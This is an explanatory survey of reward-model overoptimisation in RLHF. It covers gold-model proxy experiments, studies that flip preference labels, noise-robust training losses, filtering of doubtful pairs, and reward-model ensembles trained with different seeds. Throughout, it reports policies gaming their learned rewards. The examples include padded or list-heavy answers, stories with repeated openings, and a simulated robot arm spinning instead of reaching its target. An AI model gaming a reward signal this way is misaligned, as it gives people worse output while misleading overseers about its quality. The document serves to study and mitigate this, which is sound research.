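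The proxy judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either after reasoning in writing or immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the 32-billion-parameter gold model more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

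One policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then dropped to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. In another test, an earlier version of a reasoning judge, which agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time, trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories is apparently a poor guide to the answers that a policy will move towards.

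Policy size mattered more here than in OpenAI's experiments. With the reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, the next largest after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run, at around 460. However, these peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, and a large policy may move further in each step.

Overoptimisation also doesn't always occur within a normal training run. The best policies trained by judges that answered at once reached their highest gold ratings between steps 420 and 460, near the end of training. With one such judge, the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating. These policies might still have declined with longer training.

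### What the stand-in cannot show

A gold reward model also makes mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. The experiment therefore counts the change as an improvement, although most people would say a bad answer had replaced a correct one.

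Errors that the gold model shares with its proxies are harder to detect. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model, the proxies and the policies were all versions of GPT-3. If the gold model and a proxy both score long answers too highly, a policy that pads its answers gets high scores from both. The experiment then counts the padding as real improvement and underestimates overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could prevent their results from applying to real settings.

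*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* may contain a case of the gold model missing a flaw that people would notice. In one setting, when the policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold model compares only two stories at a time, so it may never penalise this repetition, which a reader of many stories would soon notice. The gold model had agreed with 79% of the preferences inferred from Reddit votes, but those preferences were between human-written stories, which are very different from the policy's. In 42 of 80 comparisons between policies from the two kinds of training, a different AI judge chose the policy trained by the judge that answered at once, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

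The gold model's errors could also exaggerate the fall in answer quality. An optimised policy writes answers unlike those the gold model was trained on, and the gold model may score some of them too low. Only human judgments of the same answers could show how often this happens.

The design also becomes harder to use as proxies improve, because the gold model has to be more capable than they are. For this reason, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* switched to a different gold model for its larger proxies. For the most capable reward models, there may be no stronger model to stand in for people. Lambert describes an alternative from Anthropic that doesn't need one. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored the policy with both. This can reveal errors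 specific to one half of the data, but not errors that both halves share.

Finally, a gold reward model does not reproduce the instability of human judgements. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people want as a second source of overoptimisation, but their experiment leaves it out. Aouad and colleagues add some inconsistency by using random labels, but it is of the mildest kind, because the errors are independent and follow the formula that the proxy's training assumes.

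## Experiments that add errors to the labels

Experimenters can supply the missing errors by reversing some of the labels on purpose and then training as usual. In the simplest version, every label has the same probability $e$ of being flipped, whatever the two answers are like. If a share $p$ of careful labels would favour an answer, its share after the flips is

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

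As long as the flip rate $e$ is below a half, flips move every preference share towards 50% but never past it, so each pair keeps its order. The gaps between scores shrink, however. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.57, a gap of 2 as 0.99 and a gap of 3 as 1.22. No gap can appear larger than 1.39, because even a unanimous preference becomes an 80 to 20 split.

Label errors shrink large reward gaps by a larger factor than small ones. A developer therefore can't undo the effect just by lowering the KL coefficient $\beta$, which would work if every gap shrank by the same factor. The uneven shrinkage also makes the gaps inconsistent with each other. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. The noisy labels put A 0.57 above B and B 0.99 above C, or 1.56 in total, yet they put A only 1.22 above C. No set of scores fits all three comparisons,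 so the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified and the learned scores are a compromise among them.

Random flips can reverse the order of two answers that annotators never compared directly. Suppose four answers have true scores of 3 (A), 2.8 (B), 1.4 (C) and 0 (D), and annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D many times each. After 20% of the labels are flipped, A appears to score 1.22 above D. B appears to score 0.76 above C, and C appears to score 0.76 above D, so B ends up 1.52 above D and outranks A.

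Flipping labels also makes each one less informative. If a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, finding the right order for a close pair takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would without noise. The multiple is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Noise should therefore do little harm at low flip rates and a great deal as the rate nears 50%.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If a share $e$ of the labels that should favour the shorter answer go to the longer one, and no errors go the other way, the proportion favouring the shorter answer falls from $p$ to $(1-e)p$. At $e = 0.2$, a 60% preference for the shorter answer becomes 48%, so the labels now favour the longer answer, and collecting more of them won't correct this.

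### Flips and overoptimisation in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated human feedback with language models and found that overoptimisation appeared only when they flipped enough of the labels. They made thirteen artificial annotators by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. These annotators labelled pairs of answers that Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had written to 10,000 instructions. A reward model built from the same LLaMA then picked the answer it scored highest out of up to 1,024. The thirteen annotators, this time with no labels flipped, compared the chosen answers with answers from text-davinci-003 to measure how often the chosen ones won.

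Dubois and colleagues tried label flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. Without flips, the win rate kept rising as the number of answers grew. The lowest flip rate at which it rose and then fell was 25%, and more flips seemed to make the fall worse. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt also produced no overoptimisation until the researchers added flips. Labels from real people produced overoptimisation without added flips.

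Dubois and colleagues suggest that people's inconsistency is part of the reason. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time. The figure was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the thirteen simulated annotators, and 43% for those annotators with 25% of their labels flipped. Dubois and colleagues chose that flip rate because it was the smallest they tried that gave the effect, not as an estimate of how often people err, and it left the simulated annotators less consistent than the real ones.

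In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, by contrast, gold reward fell even though every label was correct. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this:

- AlpacaFarm's proxy had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as OpenAI's largest, and larger proxies overoptimised less.
- AlpacaFarm stopped at 1,024 answers, while OpenAI went on to 60,000, so AlpacaFarm would have missed a later peak.
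- OpenAI averaged the gold reward, so a few terrible answers could pull it down. AlpacaFarm counted wins, and a terrible answer costs no more than a narrow loss.

Proxy size and the range of n seem the most likely explanations for the difference. The amount of data can't be the reason, since OpenAI used about nine times as many comparisons and still saw the fall. If so, flips move an existing peak to a smaller number of answers, within the range AlpacaFarm tested, rather than creating it. Nobody has run the two set-ups side by side to check, and AlpacaFarm's evidence comes from one curve per flip rate.

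People also judged some of the trained policies. Before preference training, the LLaMA model beat text-davinci-003 in 44% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning on the flipped labels left it at 43%, while training on the consistent GPT-4 labels raised it to 50%. Training on human labels raised it to 55%, even though people were far less consistent than GPT-4. Noisy labels from the people whose preferences count therefore seem more useful than consistent labels from GPT-4.

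### The cost of each extra error

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how much quality a policy loses at each noise rate, using a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters. (This Gao is not the Gao of the OpenAI experiment.) The researchers had a policy with 770 million parameters write eight answers to each prompt and grouped the answers into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold model, added errors to the labels and trained the policy on them with DPO. They then used the gold model to measure how often the trained policy beat the policy before DPO. They repeated this five to ten times at each noise rate, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

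The experiments added errors in three ways. The first flipped labels at random. The second drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model, with a temperature that controls how unpredictable the choices are. The third added a normally distributed error to each answer's gold reward and marked the answer with the higher resulting score as preferred, which imitates labels from an imperfect reward model.

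Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the prediction that label errors do the most damage when the noise rate is close to 50%. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, training improved the policy, which beat its starting point more than half the time. Training on purely random labels made the policy worse, and it won less than half the time.

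At the same noise rate, the three kinds of error did similar damage, even though Bradley-Terry errors should fall mostly on close pairs, where a mistake matters little. The temperatures that Gao, Alon and Metzler used may explain why. To get 20% noise on the summaries, they set the temperature to 0.9, which gives a 25% chance of error for a reward gap of 1 and 0.4% for a gap of 5. To get 45% noise, they needed a temperature of 8, which gives chances of 47% and 35%. So at the noise rates that do serious damage, Bradley-Terry errors are spread almost as evenly as random flips. At lower rates they are concentrated on close pairs, but the losses there are so small that a difference would be hard to detect.

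### Why flips in public data seem to do less harm

Most later tests flip some of the labels in public preference data. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 of Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. When the model was trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, GPT-4o-mini preferred its answers to reference answers 84.5% of the time. With 40% of the labels flipped, the rate was still 79.6%. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels, the rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5%.

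One reason is that the data were not clean to begin with. Suppose that a quarter of the original labels are already wrong, which is close to the most that random errors could account for in Anthropic's data. Flipping 20% of all labels spoils some of the correct ones but also repairs some of the wrong ones, so the new error rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35$$

When 25% of labels are already wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all labels adds only 10 points of noise, and flipping 40% adds 20 points, for an error rate of 45%. The "0%" result already includes the damage from the original 25%, so the measured decline leaves that damage out.

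This can't be the whole explanation, because on the curve that Gao, Alon and Metzler found, raising the share of wrong labels from 25% to 45% should lower the score by far more than five points. The opponent may also matter, since Nishimori and colleagues compared the model with reference answers, not with its own version from before preference training. If the model could already beat most of those answers before that training, it would keep a high score whatever it learned from the labels.

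The pairs also differed. In the 2024 experiment, both answers came from the same small model and were often nearly equal, while public datasets such as UltraFeedback pair answers from different models, which can differ greatly in quality. A large difference is easier to learn when some labels are flipped. Repetition may matter as well, because Nishimori and colleagues' language models saw each label once and so had little chance to memorise the wrong ones. In a separate test, the researchers trained a small image network for a hundred passes on 10,000 comparisons between handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With the usual logistic loss, the network's accuracy fell from 89.8% with no labels flipped to 73.9% with 20% flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped.

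Other tests on public data show larger losses. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a similar Llama model trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Its win rate against its own starting point, as judged by GPT-5, fell from 85.4% to 69.8% when 40% of the labels were flipped. Wang and colleagues also trained separate reward models and used them to pick the best of 20 answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 40% of the labels flipped, the chosen answer beat an ordinary one only 43.9% of the time, so selection made the answers worse.

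*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that randomly flipping 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback lowered a Mistral model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test that corrects for answer length, from 32.1% to 25.1%, a loss of more than a fifth. The model was trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model. The effect of wrong labels is therefore mild only for some combinations of data, opponent and method.

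### High test accuracy, bad behaviour

A developer would want to notice damage from noise before optimising a policy, and usually checks whether the reward model predicts held-out labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that this check can fail badly. The experiments used simulated robots, with a programmed true reward to check against. One robot arm had to reach a target, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and a third had to scratch an itch.

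They tried four kinds of imperfect annotator:

- One chose according to the Bradley-Terry model instead of always picking the better clip.
- One gave slightly less weight to what happened early in a clip.
- One skipped pairs in which both clips were poor.
- One made a random mistake 10% of the time.

In each case, test accuracy stayed high while the behaviour of the trained robots got much worse. With two of these annotators, the reward model was at least as accurate as one trained on perfect labels. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

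This happened because rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels on the kinds of movement in the training data, but further from it on the movements that the robots ended up making. A plausible reason is that two features that usually occur together can be distinguished only by the few pairs in which they don't. A few wrong labels among those pairs are enough to hide which feature matters, but they hardly change the accuracy on the other pairs.

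Reward models also failed without added label errors. One trained on about 52,000 comparisons for the reaching task had 96.6% test accuracy, but the robot trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because high speeds were weakly correlated with high rewards in the training data. The learned reward averaged 45.0 for this behaviour and 3.4 for that of the robot trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, most clips showed the spoon approaching from the front, and the reward model learned to favour moving it further back, even behind the person's head.

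These reward models were small networks trained from scratch on a few numerical measurements. A language model has learned much more about what its inputs mean before it is trained on any labels, so it may be less easily misled. The result still weakens the evidence from studies that add noise and report only the reward model's accuracy.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Researchers have proposed changes to the training loss that should limit the effect of flipped labels. In the notation used here, $z$ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ is the usual loss, and $\hat e$ is the noise rate the developer assumes.

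Label smoothing replaces the usual loss with $(1-\hat e)\,\ell(z) + \hat e\,\ell(-z)$, which penalizes the model for being too sure of any label. On average, this is the same as flipping the labels a second time, so it makes the scores less extreme but doesn't restore the original gaps. In the earlier example, 20% flips made a gap of 3 look like 1.22, and smoothing with $\hat e = 0.2$ shrinks it further to 0.68.

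A 2024 method called rDPO tries to restore them. It uses a loss $L$ whose average over the random flips equals the usual loss on the correct label. If the recorded label is right with probability $1-e$, we need

$$(1-e)\,L(z) + e\,L(-z) = \ell(z)$$

The same must hold with the two answers swapped:

$$(1-e)\,L(-z) + e\,L(z) = \ell(-z)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-e$ and the second by $e$, and subtracting, removes $L(-z)$. Since $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$, this leaves

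$$L(z) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(z) - e\,\ell(-z)}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, the loss is $1.33\,\ell(z) - 0.33\,\ell(-z)$, and at 40% it is $3\,\ell(z) - 2\,\ell(-z)$. This loss is correct on average over many labels, but most pairs have only one label. Because of the minus sign, the loss on a single label has no lower limit, so a flexible network can keep reducing it by widening the gap in favour of the response marked as better, even if the label is wrong. The method also needs the true noise rate, because a guess that is too low leaves part of the shrinkage in place and one that is too high exaggerates the gaps.

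Wang and colleagues derive a different loss, which amounts to putting the flip formula into the likelihood:

$$-\log\big[\hat e + (1-2\hat e)\,\sigma(z)\big]$$

(Their version differs only by a constant.) Christiano and colleagues had made the same correction in 2017, with $\hat e = 0.05$. With this correction, labels that the model rates as very unlikely have little effect on training. For example, when the model scores the recorded loser 3 points above the winner, the gradient is 0.12 with $\hat e = 0.2$, compared with 0.95 for the usual loss.

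Wang and colleagues prove that the developer needs only an upper limit on the noise rate, because overestimating it does no harm. But the proof assumes that careful annotators would all agree on every pair. In the nervous speaker example, with a gap of 1 between the warm and the blunt answer, 73% of people prefer the warm one and nobody makes a mistake. With an assumed noise rate of $\hat e = 0.2$, the fitted gap is 2.0. With $\hat e = 0.3$, it grows without limit, because the loss treats every preference for the blunt answer as an error.

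Symmetric losses, the method of Nishimori and colleagues, need no noise rate at all. A loss is symmetric if $\ell_s(z) + \ell_s(-z) = K$ for some constant $K$. Its average over random flips is then

$$(1-e)\,\ell_s(z) + e\,\big(K - \ell_s(z)\big) = (1-2e)\,\ell_s(z) + eK$$

For some losses, such as the sigmoid loss $1/(1+\exp(z))$, flipping labels only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best scores stay the same for any flip rate $e$ below a half. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, however badly a label contradicts the model.

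However, the sizes of the reward gaps are lost, because the sigmoid loss for a single pair keeps falling as the gap widens, whether people split 51 to 49 or 95 to 5. The ranking is preserved, which is all that Sun and colleagues require of a reward model and all that best-of-n uses. A KL-penalised policy also depends on the sizes, but Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right ranking still guarantees some improvement over the starting model, though not the largest possible one.

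The table shows win rates, in per cent, for Llama models with 3 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's data. The two studies used different opponents and judges, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

| Training loss | What it must know | Nishimori and colleagues: 0, 20, 40% flips | Wang and colleagues: 0, 20, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | 84.5, 81.8, 79.6 | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 |
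| Label smoothing | A guess at the noise rate | 84.3, 80.8, 79.7 | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 |
| rDPO | The noise rate | 84.4, 81.6, 79.7 | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | That it is below 50% | 85.8, 84.4, 82.1 | – |
| Flip formula in the likelihood | An upper limit | – | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 |

Label smoothing made almost no difference in either study, as the calculation above suggests. rDPO gained nothing in one study but nearly 15 points at 40% flips in the other. Nishimori and colleagues set rDPO's error rate to the rate at which they had flipped labels, which ignores the errors already in the data. At 0% flips, this makes rDPO identical to ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues searched for the best setting of each method, so their rDPO could also allow for the original errors. That probably explains part of the difference, though the two studies also used different amounts of data and other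 training settings.

A method can improve results on unflipped data without correcting wrong labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Reddit summaries with no added flips, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 72.2% and their own loss had one of 86.3%. IPO, which has no correction for flips, reached 86.5%. Ordinary DPO seems to have been overfitting there, and any loss that limits overfitting would have helped.

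The corrections made less difference for separate reward models. Across two datasets and three flip rates, the answers that a plain Llama reward model picked from sets of 20 had an average win rate of 75.5%. The average was 75.7% with either label smoothing or the rDPO correction, and 79.4% with the loss that uses the flip formula.

### Removing doubtful pairs

Developers can also discard labels they don't trust. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs with a large enough gap in gold reward, measured by the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer would win. A threshold of 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39, removed more than half the data. This consistently improved the policy when the errors came from a Bradley-Terry model or from noisy scores, because those errors fall mainly on close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate.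 A threshold of 99% left too little data and made every policy worse.

These results show what filtering could achieve if the gold reward were known, because the researchers used it to compute each pair's gap. In practice nobody has the gold reward, so a filter has to use a proxy, as Yeh and colleagues did, and it will then keep labels that share the proxy's mistakes. The same paper also reports tests of two remedies that don't need the gold reward. A stronger KL penalty didn't reduce the harm from noise and sometimes added to it. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the policies significantly worse.

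Cho and colleagues give suspicious pairs less weight instead of removing them. Their method shifts the model's parameters to narrow the average gap between winners and losers, then gives less weight to the pairs whose gaps narrow most. It doesn't need a noise rate. When they flipped 20% of the labels, the flipped labels made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth. The method therefore finds wrong labels better than chance, but about 70% of the lowest-weighted labels had not been flipped. On the Mistral model, 20% flips lowered the method's score from 35.7% to 27.8%. SimPO's score started lower and fell by about the same amount.

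### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these methods assume that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. Nishimori and colleagues allow one error rate when the first answer is better and another when the second is. They prove that this is equivalent to a single rate, because swapping the two answers turns one kind of error into the other. The result fits annotators who tend to choose whichever answer comes first. It fits the paper's example less well: an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality has a preference that doesn't depend on the answers' positions. The researchers acknowledge that real errors often depend on the pair and leave that case to future work.

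A systematic error can be harmless if it doesn't favour any feature of the answers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their method learns how large a reward gap each grade stands for. Moving labels by one grade had little effect, even when they moved every label. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. An annotator who writes "better" for "slightly better" still favours the same answer, and the method adjusts the reward gap for each grade to match.

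Afsharrad and colleagues also found that replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades left accuracy unchanged, and that the model still learned something when they replaced half. But random replacement reverses far fewer labels than flipping the same share. A random grade favors the wrong response only three times in seven, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of them, and replacing half reverses about 21%. Both rates lie in the range where Gao, Alon and Metzler found small losses.

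A correction designed for random errors can fail when the errors favour a particular feature. Cho and colleagues flipped labels based on answer length, so that the data seemed to favour short answers. They compared ordinary DPO with Dr.DPO, a noise-resistant variant that optimises for a range of datasets close to the one collected. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO. In Wang and colleagues' tests with random flips, Dr.DPO had beaten ordinary DPO at every flip rate.

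A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators were biased toward short answers or preferred them after careful judgment. To find out, the developer could have people without that bias check a sample of the labels closely.

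## Experiments that retrain the same reward model with another random seed

The labels don't fully determine the reward model. A developer who trains twice on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, gets two models that score some answers differently. If the models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at most one model can match the gold reward on that pair. Retraining therefore exposes some errors even when the gold reward is unknown, but not errors that both models make.

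### What a seed changes

During fine-tuning on preference labels, the seed sets the starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the comparisons. During pretraining, when the language model first learns to predict text, the seed sets the starting value of every weight. It also affects which texts the model is trained on if training stops before using the whole collection. Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so most experiments vary only the fine-tuning seed.

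Starting weights can survive training when the labels leave something open. Take a reward model with only two inputs, the sympathy $s$ and the length $l$ of an answer to the nervous speaker, measured on comparable scales:

$$r = w_1 s + w_2 l$$

Suppose that whenever two answers in the training data differ by $\Delta$ in sympathy, they also differ by $\Delta$ in length. The score gap is then $(w_1 + w_2)\Delta$. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value, which the seed determines. If training brings the sum of the weights to 1, a run that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, while a run that starts with −0.3 and 0.3 ends with 0.2 and 0.8.

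The two models make identical predictions on every held-out pair from the same source. But if a policy learns to pad its answers with 5 units of length and no extra sympathy, its score rises by 1 point under the first model and by 4 points under the second.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The developer can't tell these models apart by ordinary test accuracy, so they get an arbitrary one. D'Amour and colleagues found that, in image recognition, medical and language tasks, changing the seed left ordinary accuracy almost the same but changed how models performed on unusual inputs.

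They contrast this with structural failures, which every accurate model shares. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so retraining with a new seed would have produced another model that relied on it.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed matter for reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of chat answers from Anthropic's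 helpfulness data. In the third, the reward models learned to judge whether a summary agrees with its source.

The 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries and 69.2% on the chat answers, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

The models agreed much less about which answer was best. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose from the same 16 answers, they picked the same one 39% to 45% of the time, depending on model size and the comparison task. Models from the same pretraining run picked the same one 55% to 70% of the time. Random picks would match 6% of the time.

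Two reward models can pick different answers without harm if the top answers are nearly equal, so the scores matter more than the picks. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Other models from the same pretraining run measured an average gain of 1.96 points, and models from other runs measured 1.68, which is 76% of 2.21. The ratio is also 76% for the best of two summaries. Independent, normally distributed errors would produce a constant ratio like this, as in the formula for regressional Goodhart.

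Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The pairs disagreed more as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the two models came from different pretraining runs. The same happens in the example with two inputs once the policy starts writing answers that are long but not sympathetic.

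Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of its preference data to test how far a policy had exploited its reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the test may have understated this exploitation because both reward models came from language models with the same pretraining data.

### What averaging removes

If models err in different ways, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that either shared a pretraining run (fine-tuning ensembles) or came from five different runs (pretraining ensembles). Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. If it differs between models, rankings by the average score stay the same, but the lowest or median score becomes meaningless. The team therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

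The table gives the results for the largest models with plain averaging. A win means that a larger T5 reward model (11 billion parameters) scored the chosen answer higher than an answer from the starting policy. The first three rows are rough estimates calculated from the published scores, on the assumption that every model's scores vary by the same amount.

| | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Chat answers, best of 32 |
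|---|---|---|
| Score variance common to all 25 models | 76% | 81% |
| Variance specific to a pretraining run | 13% | 8% |
| Variance specific to a fine-tuning run | 11% | 11% |
| Win rate, single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Win rate, fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Win rate, pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

A fine-tuning ensemble can average out only the variation in the third row, while a pretraining ensemble can also average out the variation in the second. Consistent with this, switching from a fine-tuning to a pretraining ensemble raised the win rate by 2.7 points for summaries, where the pretraining run matters more, and by 1.1 points for chat answers.

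The variance that all the models have in common includes both the gold reward and any errors they share, and nothing in the scores can separate the two. To see why this limits ensembles, suppose that each of $k$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

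$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{k}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. With $\sigma = 1$ and five models, the variance is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 0.6 if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.5.

The two-input example has a shared error of this kind. Averaged over many seeds, the models' weights are 0.5 for sympathy and 0.5 for padding. If the user cares only about sympathy, the ensemble still gives 2.5 points for 5 units of padding, because averaging removes only the variation between seeds.

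Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning, but they didn't end overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models on the Reddit summaries. The evaluating model's average score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for policies trained with a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for those trained with a pretraining ensemble. The scores of policies trained with pretraining ensembles of larger reward models showed no such fall.

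The T5 evaluator learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, however, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, to compare answers. Ensembles again beat single models. Pretraining ensembles beat fine-tuning ensembles by a significant margin for the best of 64 summaries, but not for the best of 32 chat answers. Further reinforcement learning lowered the win rate in more cases with PaLM 2 as the evaluator than with T5, which suggests that the T5 evaluator missed some overoptimisation.

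### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues examined the policies' answers to see what the policies had learned to exploit. In Anthropic's preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the pretraining ensemble, the share rose to about 50%. It rose about as much when a policy was trained against a single member, for three of the five members.

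The labels gave no reason to favour lists, so the reward models seem to have extrapolated in a similar way despite their different seeds, rather than simply learning a bias from the annotators. The result with three of the five members also shows that an error can survive averaging even if it isn't equally strong in every model. If three models overrate lists and the other two score them about right, the average still overrates them.

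With the ensemble, Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Annotators slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but the trained policy went far beyond anything in the data. On the task where summaries had to agree with a source, the policies instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which contain less that can be wrong.

These changes may not all be bad for users, some of whom may like lists. But the labels don't justify changes of this size, and using an ensemble didn't reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which the members of an ensemble disagreed about borderline cases but agreed too much about inputs far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such inputs.

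### A more favourable result with simulated labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles could practically eliminate overoptimisation. They repeated the design of OpenAI's 2022 experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model from AlpacaFarm labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in one condition they flipped a quarter of the labels. They trained the five proxies in each ensemble on the same labels, varying only the fine-tuning seed. Most of the results come from 44-million-parameter proxies.

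They combined the scores in three ways:

- The plain average.
- The lowest of the five scores.
- The average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five scores.

The last two methods are practical versions of pessimism, since they lower the scores of answers on which the models disagree. If one model overrates an answer by 5 points and the other four are right, the average rises by 1 point and the lowest score doesn't rise at all. If all five models overrate it by 5 points, every method does too.

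In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the gold reward never fell with either pessimistic method, with or without wrong labels. Plain averaging did overoptimise when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those labels, the final gold reward was still up to about 75% higher with ensembles than with single models, compared with up to about 30% higher when all the labels were right.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited the gains. The policy was exploiting disagreement among the five reward models. With wrong labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the plain average, but only about 20% when training penalised that variance.

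Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well in most tests, which fits the variance formula. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, going from four models to five lowers the error variance only from 0.625 to 0.6 times that of a single model.

Coste and colleagues chose the 25% error rate to imitate disagreement among human annotators, which they put at around 25% or more. Two annotators who each err independently on a quarter of pairs would disagree on 37.5% of them, so the simulated labels were noisier than a 25% disagreement rate implies. The noise also suited ensembles, because random flips don't favour any feature and so give the five models no common reason to overrate lists or length, whereas human labels may.

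The studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold reward model's scores, which would not reveal an error that the gold model shared with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues also counted lists and measured the length of answers. They trained each policy roughly to convergence, and they note that Coste and colleagues instead tracked reward during training, when a policy may not yet have found the highest-scoring answers at a given KL divergence.

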